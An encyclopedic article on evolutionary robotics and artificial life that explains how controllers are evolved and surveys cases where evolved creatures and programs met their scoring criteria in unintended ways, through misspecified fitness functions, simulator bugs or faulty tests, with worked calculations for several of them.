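# Evolved controllers that surprised their designers: the record from evolutionary robotics and artificial life

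## How a controller is evolved and what counts as a surprise

In evolutionary robotics, engineers design robots by artificial evolution. They evolve a robot's controller, the network, circuit or program that turns sensor readings into actions, rather than designing it by hand. A computer generates many candidates at random, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. This kind of search is called an evolutionary algorithm, and the best-known type is the genetic algorithm. Since about 1990, researchers have evolved controllers for wheeled and walking robots and for simulated animals, and have applied the same method to electronic circuits and ordinary software. Many of them have reported results that met the stated criterion in a way nobody intended.

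Much of this work belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computers, robots and other artificial media. The field took its name from a workshop that the computer scientist Christopher Langton organised at Los Alamos in 1987. Evolutionary robotics followed in the early 1990s, according to Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), whose survey *Evolutionary Robotics* covers experiments up to about 1998. They write that the motive was that designers could not foresee every problem a robot would meet and had few principles to guide them in writing a controller by hand.

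A group at the University of Sussex that included two of the survey's authors built special hardware to run the many trials that evolution needs. The field grew quickly once engineers in Lausanne introduced Khepera, a miniature robot that many laboratories could afford, so groups could repeat one another's experiments on the same type of machine. Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi, of the National Research Council in Rome, evolved neural networks in simulation and then loaded them onto Kheperas. In one series of experiments, the task was to clear an arena of small cylinders.

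### One evolutionary run

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole process on a physical robot. The robot was a Khepera, a disc 55 mm across and weighing 70 g. It has two wheels, each with its own motor, and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects, six at the front and two at the back. Floreano and Mondada put it in a ring-shaped corridor between 8 and 12 cm wide and wanted it to keep moving without touching anything.

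The controller was a small neural network with eight input units, one for each sensor, and two output units, one for each wheel. Each link from an input to an output multiplied its signal by a number called a weight. Each output unit added up its weighted signals, adjusted for a threshold, and converted the result into a wheel speed. The output units also received their own previous values, so the robot's next movement depended partly on its last one.

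The algorithm alters the network indirectly, by changing a string of numbers, the genotype, that lists all the weights and thresholds. Sixteen of the numbers set the links from sensors to wheels, and the rest set the thresholds and the feedback between the outputs. The run began with 80 strings of small random numbers. For each string, a workstation built the corresponding network, connected it by cable to the robot's sensors and motors, and let the robot drive for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds. The robot then moved at random wheel speeds for five seconds so that the next network would not start where the previous one had stopped.

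During each trial the workstation computed a score. The rule for computing it is the fitness function, the automatic measure that decides which candidates the algorithm copies:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

All three quantities run from 0 to 1. V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, and i is the reading of the most active sensor. The three factors therefore reward speed, straight driving and distance from obstacles. A robot with V = 0.5, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.3 scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28. Because the factors multiply, a robot scores 0 if it stands still or is so close to a wall that a sensor gives its maximum reading. Because of the square root, even a difference of 0.04 between the wheels lowers the score by a fifth.

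After all 80 trials, the algorithm drew strings at random for copying, with better odds for those that had scored higher. With a probability of 0.1, it applied crossover, which cuts two strings at the same point and exchanges their tails. Mutation, with a probability of 0.2, changed a number by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. The resulting 80 strings formed the next generation, and the trials began again. One generation took about 39 minutes, so 100 generations took about 65 hours.

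In the first generations the best candidates moved forward at about 2 mm per second, and most of the others turned on the spot. By about the fiftieth generation the best ones drove complete laps without touching the walls, and later generations improved only in speed. The best controllers also worked in other rooms, under other lighting and on other Khepera robots. They avoided a problem with a classic hand-designed controller, in which an active sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other, so the robot stalls when matching sensors on the left and right are equally active. The evolved networks kept the robot moving because their feedback links made the wheel speeds depend on earlier readings as well as present ones.

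Two features of the final behaviour do not correspond to any term in the formula. The motors could drive the robot at 80 mm per second, but the best candidates never exceeded 48, even when Floreano and Mondada continued the run to 200 generations. They attribute this to the sensors, which gave a new reading only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot would have travelled 24 mm between readings, in a corridor at most 65 mm wider than itself. The second feature is the direction of travel. The robot is round, its wheels turn equally well both ways, and the formula scores forward and backward driving alike, but in every run the robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Candidates that drove the other way got stuck in corners or failed to detect a wall at their side, and soon disappeared from the population.

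### Simulation or a physical robot

Most experimenters, according to Meyer and colleagues, evolve controllers in simulation and then load the best ones onto a robot as a check. This can save a lot of time. Nick Jakobi at Sussex needed about two hours of simulation to evolve a walking controller for an eight-legged robot. Simulation also avoids wear on the robot. The Khepera robot ran for weeks, much of that time crashing into walls, and Floreano and Mondada thought that most other robots of the day would have broken down.

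They chose hardware because a simulation contains only the physics that somebody has put into it. Simulation can also be slower, since a real camera delivers an image sooner than a computer can simulate the scene, the camera and the recording. And a controller may not behave on the robot as it did in simulation. The loss of performance when a controller is moved from simulation to a robot is now known as the reality gap.

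The choice between simulation and hardware also affects which surprises can arise. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by practitioners, points out that physics simulators rarely match the world exactly, and that evolution can amplify a small flaw when the flaw raises the score. A programmer who tests one design might never run into the flaw, but an algorithm that tests thousands and copies whatever scores well has many chances to. Hardware removes errors of simulated physics, but accidents can still affect a physical test, such as where the last candidate left the robot. The five seconds of random driving were a precaution against this.

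### Evolution without a fitness function

Selection by a fitness function resembles horse breeding, in which the breeder decides what counts as a good horse and breeds from the animals that fit. Most engineering work uses this kind of selection. The other kind has no score or target. The experimenter fills a computer's memory with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, and lets them compete for processor time or storage space. Programs that get copied become common, and the rest die out.

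Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution itself, but some have thought them necessary for more ambitious goals. Channon and Damper argued in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* that purely artificial selection, as in the traditional genetic algorithm, is fundamentally inadequate for evolving systems that keep growing in complexity.

In an open-ended system, the experimenter has no fitness function to get wrong, so a surprise has to come from a rule of the artificial world whose consequences the experimenter had not worked out, a fault in the software, or a mistaken idea of what would evolve.

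### Why an algorithm can surprise its author

The author of an algorithm may not know what it will do, even though its instructions are unambiguous. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result, going back to Alan Turing, that for many programs the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. Strictly, the theorem is that no single procedure can predict the behaviour of all programs. A simulated run of 100 generations is finite, so someone could trace it with pencil and paper, but that would amount to running it very slowly. With a physical robot even that is impossible, because the outcome also depends on the corridor, the lighting and the noise in the sensors, which are not in the code.

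The other reason is that the fitness function specifies only part of what the experimenter wants, because people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Lehman and colleagues report that Christian Gagné and co-workers used evolution to design a system of lenses, and that the result beat designs an earlier study had proposed as probably optimal by a factor of two. The evolved design met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Presumably nobody had thought to limit the thickness because no optical engineer would have proposed such a lens.

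Omissions of this kind do harm because the search often finds a loophole in the measure, which can be easier to reach, before it finds the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to maximise it.

### Defining surprise

Lehman and colleagues define surprise broadly, as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether these come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Surprise therefore depends on the experimenter as well as the system, so a run that surprises a novice may not surprise a veteran.

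Others wanted a stricter standard. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, a companion to their 1999 article "Design, observation, surprise!", complained that researchers attached the word "emergent" to anything unexpected and then felt excused from explaining it. They proposed a test with three conditions:

- **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
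- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the behaviour of the running system as a whole, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** The two languages differ, and the causal link between the interactions described in L1 and the behaviour described in L2 is not obvious to the observer.

The test depends on how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to connect the two descriptions. Simulated wasps that follow local rules for placing bricks and build structures like real nests pass the test. A wall-following robot with one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls fails, because anyone who knows the two routines can work out the result. Flocking in simulated birds passed in 1987 but arguably no longer does, because the technique has become common in computer graphics. Ronald and colleagues accept that the verdict therefore depends on the observer's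 sophistication. That makes the test awkward for anyone who regards emergence as a property of the system alone.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, later applied the test to evolved robots and concluded that they pass. Here L1 consists of sensor readings and motor actions, and L2 of behaviour such as avoiding obstacles. An engineer who knows all the parts still cannot fully explain how the robot produces that behaviour. Ronald and Sipper called this "unsurprising surprise", because an engineer who chooses evolution expects this kind of result.

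Behavior caused by a software bug can count as a surprise under one standard but not the other. Suppose a simulated creature moves very fast because of an error in the collision code. The programmer did not expect it, which is enough to make it a surprise under Lehman and colleagues' definition. Under the stricter test, the observer must know the design, including the error, and the speed is usually easy to explain once the programmer has found the error. Many of the best-known episodes are surprises only in the broad sense.

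A reader who already knows the explanation is poorly placed to judge whether a result was surprising. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. They also hold that experimenters are in general well placed to report their own surprise. This is reasonable up to a point, but experimenters can exaggerate an earlier expectation as easily as they can forget it. Ronald and colleagues suggested a better safeguard in passing, which is for researchers to write down what they expect before the run. Floreano and Mondada wrote that one would logically expect their robot to drive equally in either direction, but this statement appeared in the same paper that reported the opposite result.

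### Wrong measures, faulty tests and valid solutions

A surprise can come from a fitness function that measures the wrong thing, a faulty simulator or test, or a sound solution that nobody expected. Writers on the subject often confuse the three. An experimenter has to rewrite a wrong measure and repair a faulty simulator or test, but can keep a sound solution and perhaps learn from it.

A fitness function is misspecified when its highest-scoring solutions are not what the experimenter wanted. If the Khepera formula had no factor for straight driving, for example, a robot that spun fast in the middle of the corridor could score as well as one that drove laps. The fault would lie only in the formula, not in the physics, because a robot that spun in simulation would also spin on the laboratory floor.

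When the simulator is faulty, the high score depends on something that could not happen outside it. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' own energy model. The algorithm returned an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The physicists did want low energy, but their model calculated it wrongly for arrangements they had never considered. Lehman and colleagues instead list this case under misspecified fitness functions, which is defensible because the model was the fitness function.

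A test can also be faulty when both the measure and the physics are sound. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved networks that were supposed to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters had strictly alternated food and poison. Some high-scoring networks ignored the objects almost entirely and reversed their response each time, which was always correct. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. Researchers call such a solution an exploit, whether the flaw is in the measure, the simulator or the test.

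Khepera's tendency to drive with its six sensors in front was a legitimate solution rather than an exploit, because it did what Floreano and Mondada wanted, on the real robot, for a reason they could check. Telling the two apart may take work, since either can produce an implausibly good score. When Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one selected input signal, the solution seemed to have too few rules to do the job, and the team suspected an error in the scoring. They tested it on every possible input, and it was right each time. It could do without the missing rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the others. The same rules might well have failed on software that evaluated them in a different order.

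## Evolved creatures and controllers in physics simulations and games

Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, encountered both a misspecified fitness function and a faulty simulator while evolving virtual animals. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a film about four minutes long, shows the successful creatures, which were built from blocks and could swim, walk, jump, follow a light or compete for a green cube. A set of outtakes shows others that cheated in ways he had not expected.

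### Creatures that scored by falling over

Sims evolved bodies and controllers together. The genotype was a set of growth instructions. Each instruction described a rigid block, the joint that attached it to its neighbour, and a small neural circuit for that joint. An instruction could refer to itself, or several times to another instruction, so one mutation could give a creature a row of similar legs, each with its own copy of the circuit. A typical population held 300 creatures. The best-scoring fifth survived each generation, and their offspring replaced the rest. A hundred generations took about three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

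To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early runs instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

A simple calculation shows why falling paid. Suppose a rigid tower of height h metres tips over about the edge of its base. Its centre of mass starts at a height of h/2 and ends up about h/2 to one side. Over ten seconds, its average ground speed is therefore

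(h/2) / 10 = h/20 metres per second

In a 10-second trial, a 10-metre tower scores 0.5 m/s by falling over. A crawler that moves at 0.2 m/s covers 2 metres in that time, so any tower taller than 4 metres beats it. A 5-metre tower that starts with a three-degree lean reaches the ground in about two and a half seconds and can lie still for the rest of the trial.

The tower is also much easier for evolution to find because it needs no working controller. A crawler needs joints in suitable places and a controller that moves them in the right order. Greater size also helped the tower more than the crawler. Sims made muscle strength proportional to the cross-section of the blocks, while mass grew with their volume, so doubling a crawler's dimensions gave it four times the strength but eight times the weight. The tower used no muscle, and its score rose with its height.

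The physics was sound, since a real tower would fall the same way. The fault was in the measure, which gave credit for energy the creature had at the start because of its height. Sims changed the trial so that each creature first settled under gravity, with friction and muscles switched off, and scoring began only after its centre of mass stopped sinking. He used a similar settling period when he later had pairs of creatures compete for the cube, because otherwise a tall creature could win by toppling onto it.

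For swimming, Sims gave more weight to speed in the final phase of the trial, because a creature could give itself one good push at the start and coast for much of the rest. He also used the greatest distance from the starting point, which favoured swimming straight over swimming in circles. Sims described the falling problem and the settling period in print in 1994, so this part of the account does not rely on memories from decades later.

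Settling removes the energy of an unstable stance, but a tower with a broad enough base could stand through it and then tip itself over with a push. A jumping experiment by Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, produced creatures that tipped themselves over.

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposed a new algorithm for evolving bodies and controllers in the style of Sims. Krčah initially scored jumping by the greatest height that the creature's centre of mass reached during the test. This often worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, a run produced a tall tower that did not move. If the centre of mass is halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm scores 14.5 cm, while a motionless 30 cm tower scores 15 cm.

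Krčah then changed the measure so that standing height would not count. He scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall, and their recorded jumps were almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, so that the foot swung up into the air. A creature that lands on its head with the pole upright scores roughly the length of the pole without jumping.

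Anyone looking only at the numbers would have seen a great success. Lehman and colleagues do not report how Krčah repaired the second measure, but the flaw is easy to fix by having the program find the lowest point of the body again at every moment, instead of following the block that was lowest at the start. A creature that turns over then gains almost nothing, because its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part, which has the same effect if the program updates which part is lowest.

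Such an exploit can also distort a comparison between algorithms. Krčah ran each configuration 30 times and counted how many evaluations an algorithm needed before a creature reached a set winning score. He reported that his method was about twice as fast as a standard genetic algorithm. If a tower could reach the winning score in the jumping task, the count would partly measure how quickly each algorithm found towers. His conference slides list jumping among the four tasks but do not mention the towers or the poles. Those details come from the 2018 collection, which he co-authored, and it does not report how many runs went wrong.

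### Energy from errors in the physics

Sims's swimmers exploited the way his simulator calculated motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first used Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation through time. It calculates each part's velocity and acceleration at one instant, moves the part as if both stayed constant for a short time step, and repeats. This worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors accumulated and drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

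A weight on a spring without friction shows how such an error can add energy. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and w its angular frequency, which is higher the faster it oscillates. The spring gives it an acceleration of −w²x. One Euler step of length dt therefore produces a new position and velocity:

x′ = x + v dt

v′ = v − w²x dt

For each unit of mass, the energy is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

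E′ = ½[(v − w²x dt)² + w²(x + v dt)²]

When the squares are multiplied out, the two terms that contain x times v cancel, and what remains is

E′ = E × (1 + (w dt)²)

The energy of a real spring would stay constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. If w dt = 0.1, each step adds 1%. After 100 steps, which is less than two full swings, the energy has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. At a tenth of the frequency, w dt is 0.01, and the same 100 steps add only about 1% in total. A programmer who checked the simulator with slow movements could easily miss the error, while a creature that twitched fast enough would gain a lot from it. The swimmers were more complicated than a spring, because their muscles supplied energy and the simulated water took some away, so the calculation shows the mechanism but not how much speed they gained.

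Shorter steps reduce the error but do not remove it. Halving the step length reduces the growth in the spring's energy over the same period from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.65. The simulator that Sims described in 1994 used a more accurate method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which samples the forces several times in each step, estimates the error and adjusts the step length accordingly. The simulator therefore takes shorter steps when a creature twitches rapidly.

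A separate bug affected jumping. When a creature brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. After Sims fixed both bugs, his runs produced many ways of moving that respected the simulated physics. He concluded that evolution would find any bug that let a creature gain energy from nothing, even a rounding error, and that this was an amusing but not necessarily practical way to debug a simulator.

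Other researchers rebuilt or extended Sims's system with different physics. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* lists several versions, including one by Taylor and Massey that used a commercial physics engine and one by Lipson and Pollack that moved a creature through a series of balanced positions. The second method leaves out momentum, so energy cannot build up as it does in Euler's method, but the simulator also cannot represent hopping or any other movement that depends on momentum. Lipson and Pollack built real robots from their virtual crawlers, which is a much stronger check than a second simulation.

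Nearly twenty years after Sims, soft robots exploited a similar weakness. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, noted that evolved bodies were still not obviously more complex than Sims's, and considered whether rigid parts were to blame. They built creatures from small cells of soft and stiff material, some of which acted as muscles by expanding and contracting. To save computing time, the simulator used short time steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for bodies with few.

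Some runs then produced creatures with only a few cells. During one of the long time steps, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed them upwards, which gave the creature energy that didn't come from its muscles. The creature vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

The length of the time step matters a great deal. A cell moving down at 0.5 m/s sinks 0.5 mm into the ground in a step of one millisecond, and 5 mm in a step of ten milliseconds. If the correcting force behaves like a spring, the energy it gives back rises with the square of the depth, so the longer step yields a hundred times as much. The genotype determined the number of cells, which determined the time step, so the experimenters had in effect let the genotype set the accuracy of the simulation.

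Lehman and colleagues report that the team made three repairs: it increased the damping when a creature touched the ground, raised the minimum body size, and changed the time step calculation so that cells sank into the ground less. Researchers usually fix such exploits one bug at a time, although they have also compared more general remedies.

It is relatively easy to check whether a simulated creature exploits an error in the physics code, because the experimenter can run the same genotype again, record every force and alter one line of the code. If the creature stops moving when the line changes, the cause is clear. How common exploits are is much harder to estimate from these cases, because people report the runs that went wrong in an interesting way and rarely count the others. Engineers also can't use a creature that depends on a simulator error to learn how a real body could move.

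### A brake controller for aircraft landing on a carrier

Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved a program to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and tested it in a simulation. The aircraft's hook catches a cable that runs to two drums, and the program applies pressure to the drums to slow the aircraft. It has to stop the aircraft before the end of the deck without overloading the cable, the hook, the airframe or the pilot.

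Feldt expected the task to take many generations. Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs instead appeared almost at once and seemed to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. Feldt found nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. He found that it miscalculated the force when the hook caught the cable.

A number stored in a fixed amount of computer memory has a maximum value. A 16-bit counter, for example, runs from 0 to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to 0. Feldt's programs could set the braking so high that the calculated force exceeded the maximum and came out as zero. The scoring code then calculated no stress on the aircraft and no harmful deceleration of the pilot, and gave a perfect score.

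The program's output was an enormous force, but it was scored as a gentle one. Lehman and colleagues do not explain how an aircraft under zero force also came to a stop in the simulation. Presumably the overflow affected the number used to assess stress and not the one used to slow the aircraft, or the force came out as zero only at some moments.

On a real deck, the result would have been violent. Suppose a 20-tonne aircraft arrives at 60 m/s. Stopping it evenly over 90 metres requires a deceleration of v²/2d = 3,600/180 = 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, and a force of 400,000 newtons. If the drums locked and the cable gave way by only 5 metres, the deceleration would be 360 m/s² and the force 7.2 million newtons. The cable, the hook or part of the aircraft would probably break first. The aircraft might then run off the end of the deck, too slow to fly, while the broken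 cable whipped across the deck. The maximum pressure of real brakes might make the outcome less extreme, but the controller would still be commanding far more force than the aircraft could stand.

Feldt's wider project aimed to produce programs that fail in different situations. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a safety-critical program side by side so that the majority can outvote a version that fails, but this helps only if the versions don't fail together. In *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, Feldt (1998) used genetic programming, the evolution of program code, to produce 435 versions of a braking controller and analysed how they failed. In a related study, he tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 cases and found that they failed differently, although the best programs differed only to a limited extent. A fault in a shared simulator would undermine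 majority voting. If every version evolved against the same overflow, many could make the same excessive demand, and the vote would not catch the error.

Lehman and colleagues do not describe how Feldt fixed the problem. A programmer could use a larger number format, make the calculation stop at its maximum instead of returning to zero, or reject any run that overflowed. Limiting the pressure to what the physical brakes could supply would also help. Feldt later drew on the episode in his work on using evolution to test software.

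### Loopholes in games

Evolved behaviour in a game can depend on a programming error, even though the game has no outside physics to match. This happened in NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), a video game in which players train teams of simulated robots by evolution while the game runs. Players put up walls so that their robots would learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that took them up the vertical walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in Torque, the software that handled the game's physics. NERO's developers closed the loophole before releasing the polished version in 2005, and the robots then evolved to walk around the walls.

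Cheating is harder to define in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Researchers often use Atari games to compare learning algorithms by score. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg reported that a simple evolutionary algorithm had produced controllers that used two bugs in the game.

In one case, the controller lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but did not take away a life when the player died, so the controller could repeat the move until the trial ended at 100,000 frames. This bug was already known. In the other case, the controller triggered a new bug with a particular sequence of moves on the first level. Instead of going on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink, and the controller collected points rapidly while moving about with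 no obvious aim. The score counter could show no more than 99,999 and rolled over to zero many times. The controller's total was close to a million, against a previous best of about 24,000.

The result was valid under the benchmark's rules, because the task was to get a high score in this program. But it measured skill at the game poorly, since nearly all of the fortyfold improvement came from one bug. People had played Q\*bert for decades, and Lehman and colleagues note that even its original developers did not know about the bug, although they had worked on a different version. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a fix. Fixing the game would make new scores hard to compare with old ones, so a researcher might prefer to leave the bug in and separately report the controller's score without it.

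The tic-tac-toe player came from a competition in a graduate course that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. Most entries searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network. Its author used output units whose values grew exponentially so that the network could choose squares over a wide range. As a result, a modest change inside the network could move its choice very far across the board.

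The evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Storing every square of a board a million squares wide and a million high takes a trillion entries, whereas a program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed two numbers for the same move. The move was arguably legal on an infinite board, although Lehman and colleagues describe it as a request for a non-existent move. They do not mention a change to the rules, but the organisers could have limited the coordinates or replayed games that ended in a crash, and the other students could have stored their boards differently.

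### The arm with a disabled motor

Researchers first noticed most of these exploits because the score was too good or came too soon. In a 1996 experiment, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen instead noticed that evolution was taking too long. They were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, the OSCAR-6, to a target point in the air. After they modified the simulator, the same kind of experiment took five times as long as before.

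When the researchers watched the arm, they found that their changes had accidentally disabled its main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards a distant target. The best networks instead moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the jerk turned the whole robot slightly. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

The score was correct, since the arm did reach the target, and the networks succeeded despite the fault rather than by exploiting it. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the repair, which was presumably to reconnect the motor. Whether the movement would work on a real arm depends on friction at the base. With no friction, the slow movement would turn the robot one way and the whip would turn it equally far back, so the two would cancel. With enough friction, the base stays still during the slow movement and slips only during the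 whip. An engineer who wanted to use this method on a real arm with a broken motor would therefore need to know how the simulator treated friction in that joint.

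## Controllers evolved on or for real robots

When every trial takes place on a real robot, the experimenter does not have to model the friction in a joint. The experimenter still has to choose a fitness function, and the apparatus introduces its own errors, such as those caused by changing daylight and faulty control software. Experiments with physical robots between 1994 and 2007 produced several behaviours that their designers had not planned. Most were valid solutions, but a few depended on accidental conditions in the laboratory.

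### Shortcuts that the Khepera formula blocked

Floreano and Mondada's 1994 corridor experiment used the formula Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i) to score controllers. Its factors reward speed, straight driving and distance from obstacles, and each rules out one way of scoring without travelling round the corridor. The table gives the scores of four behaviours under this formula and under a version without the straight-driving factor.

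| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Full formula | Without the factor for straight driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spinning on the spot at full speed, far from the walls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving at full speed with a sensor right against a wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving at half speed in a slight curve, fairly near a wall | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

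The factor for straight driving reduces a spinning robot's score from the best possible to zero. The slow robots that led the first generations moved at a fortieth of the top speed, so they could score no more than about 0.025. This was still higher than a spinning robot's score, so selection could favor them.

### Returning to a charger

Two years later, Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, removed the factor for straight driving. They wanted to test whether a more complex behaviour would appear if they simplified the formula and enriched the robot's surroundings. The score at each step was now

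Φ = V × (1 − i)

They pointed out that a robot could do reasonably well under this formula by spinning far from the walls.

The Khepera robot now moved in a dark arena of 40 by 45 cm. In one corner, a tower of small lamps stood over a patch of floor painted black to represent a battery charger. The robot had two sensors for ambient light, one for the black floor, and a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. Passing over the patch recharged the battery instantly and so prolonged the trial, up to a limit of 150 steps. Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time. They estimated that with the real one, which ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, the experiment would have lasted about six years instead of ten days.

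Floreano and Mondada added up each robot's scores and divided the total by 150, however long the robot had lasted, so spinning was not the best strategy. A robot that spun perfectly until its battery ran out would score 50/150, or 0.33, whereas they calculated that about 0.7 was achievable in practice. A robot gained nothing by staying on the charger either, because they excluded the steps it spent there from the total. They did this as a precaution, but later found that the formula gave almost zero there anyway because the walls were so close.

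After 240 generations, the best robot crossed the arena in long, nearly straight lines and returned to the charger when it had only about a tenth of its charge left, enough for roughly five more steps. It stayed there only long enough to turn round. When Floreano and Mondada started it from four positions equally far from the charger, it avoided the charger if its battery was full and drove straight there if its battery was nearly empty. When they switched off the lamps, it was driving in a circle in the middle of the arena when its trial ended, which they interpreted as a search for the light.

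Floreano and Mondada also recorded the activity of the network's five internal units. One unit's activity rose as the battery ran low and also varied with the robot's position and the direction it faced. They compared this unit, with reservations, to the cells in a rat's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular place. They argued that a robot that reacted only to its current sensor readings could not have behaved this way. When they cut the network's feedback links, the robot could not navigate properly.

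Floreano and Mondada describe the return to the charger as a goal that the robot created for itself. The fitness formula contains no term for the charger, but under the trial's rules a robot that found it could collect points for up to three times as long. The experimenters had therefore built in a strong reward for recharging, and they were looking for this behaviour. It was less predictable that the network would use one unit for both navigation and battery monitoring.

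The robot also missed the charger from some starting positions, usually by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 cm. Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment with different initial weights and reached similar performance in 150 generations. When the arena contained obstacles from the start, the robots did not learn to recharge regularly. Adding obstacles after the robots had learned to find the charger worked only slightly better. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the charger from only a few places.

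### A robot that approached a triangle

*Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes robots evolved at Sussex to use vision. The robot was a cylinder 15 cm across that hung from a gantry, a frame with motors that moved the robot horizontally. A camera pointed down at a tilted mirror, which turned to show the view in the direction the robot faced. Software converted the network's outputs into the movements a two-wheeled robot would have made.

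The camera delivered 64 by 64 pixels, but the network received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the image, each on a scale from 0 to 15. The genotype set the position and size of these patches and the wiring of the network. Each generation had 30 candidates and took about an hour and a half.

The robot's first task was to approach a strip of white paper 150 cm wide. Its score for a trial was the sum of its distances from the opposite wall, recorded 20 times over about 25 seconds. Each candidate had four trials with different starting directions, and only its worst score counted. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. Harvey and colleagues then picked a robot whose behaviour seemed interesting from a random population and filled the next population with copies of it. Two runs from this population produced good controllers in fewer than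 10 generations. Human judgement therefore contributed to the result, and Harvey and colleagues say they had too few runs for any statistical conclusion.

The next target was narrower, at 22 cm wide. The robot that had done best on the wide target did very badly on this one, but within six generations a controller appeared that could find it from many starting positions. It could also follow a white cylinder pushed around the arena, although no fitness function had selected for that behavior. Other controllers failed this test. They had come to rely on other bright features of the room and tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls when they started from a new position.

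For the last task, Harvey and colleagues put a white rectangle and a white triangle on one wall, each 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high. A robot gained points for approaching the triangle, at three times the rate once it was close, and lost points if it came close to the rectangle. They started from the population that had evolved for the narrow target, and after about 15 more generations some controllers approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions.

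The best controller used only two of the three patches. It drove the robot straight ahead when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and otherwise made it turn. A robot that faced the edge of the rectangle often began to approach it. As the rectangle grew in the image, both patches became bright, and the robot turned away towards the triangle. Patch 1 also became bright as the robot approached the triangle, but here the two patches lay across the outline so that a slight turn made patch 1 dark again while patch 2 stayed bright. The robot then continued on almost its original course.

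This solution is simple, but it depends on the outlines of these two shapes and the robot's movement. The robot might well have treated a tilted rectangle with one sloping edge as a triangle. Harvey and colleagues report that the controller worked from many other starting positions near the far wall, but they do not report trying it on other shapes.

### Accidents in the gantry laboratory

In the gantry experiment, a software error disabled all the touch sensors while the robots evolved to approach the white paper. Harvey and colleagues found the error only later. The robots had to avoid the walls by vision alone, which made the task much harder than intended.

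The same error turned one of the network's touch inputs into a source of random noise between 0 and 0.25. In the controller that followed the moving cylinder, this noise fed two feedback loops that made the robot turn on the spot when it had no target in view. Because the evolved controller made use of a fault in the apparatus, repairing the sensor without evolving the network again might have left the robot unable to search.

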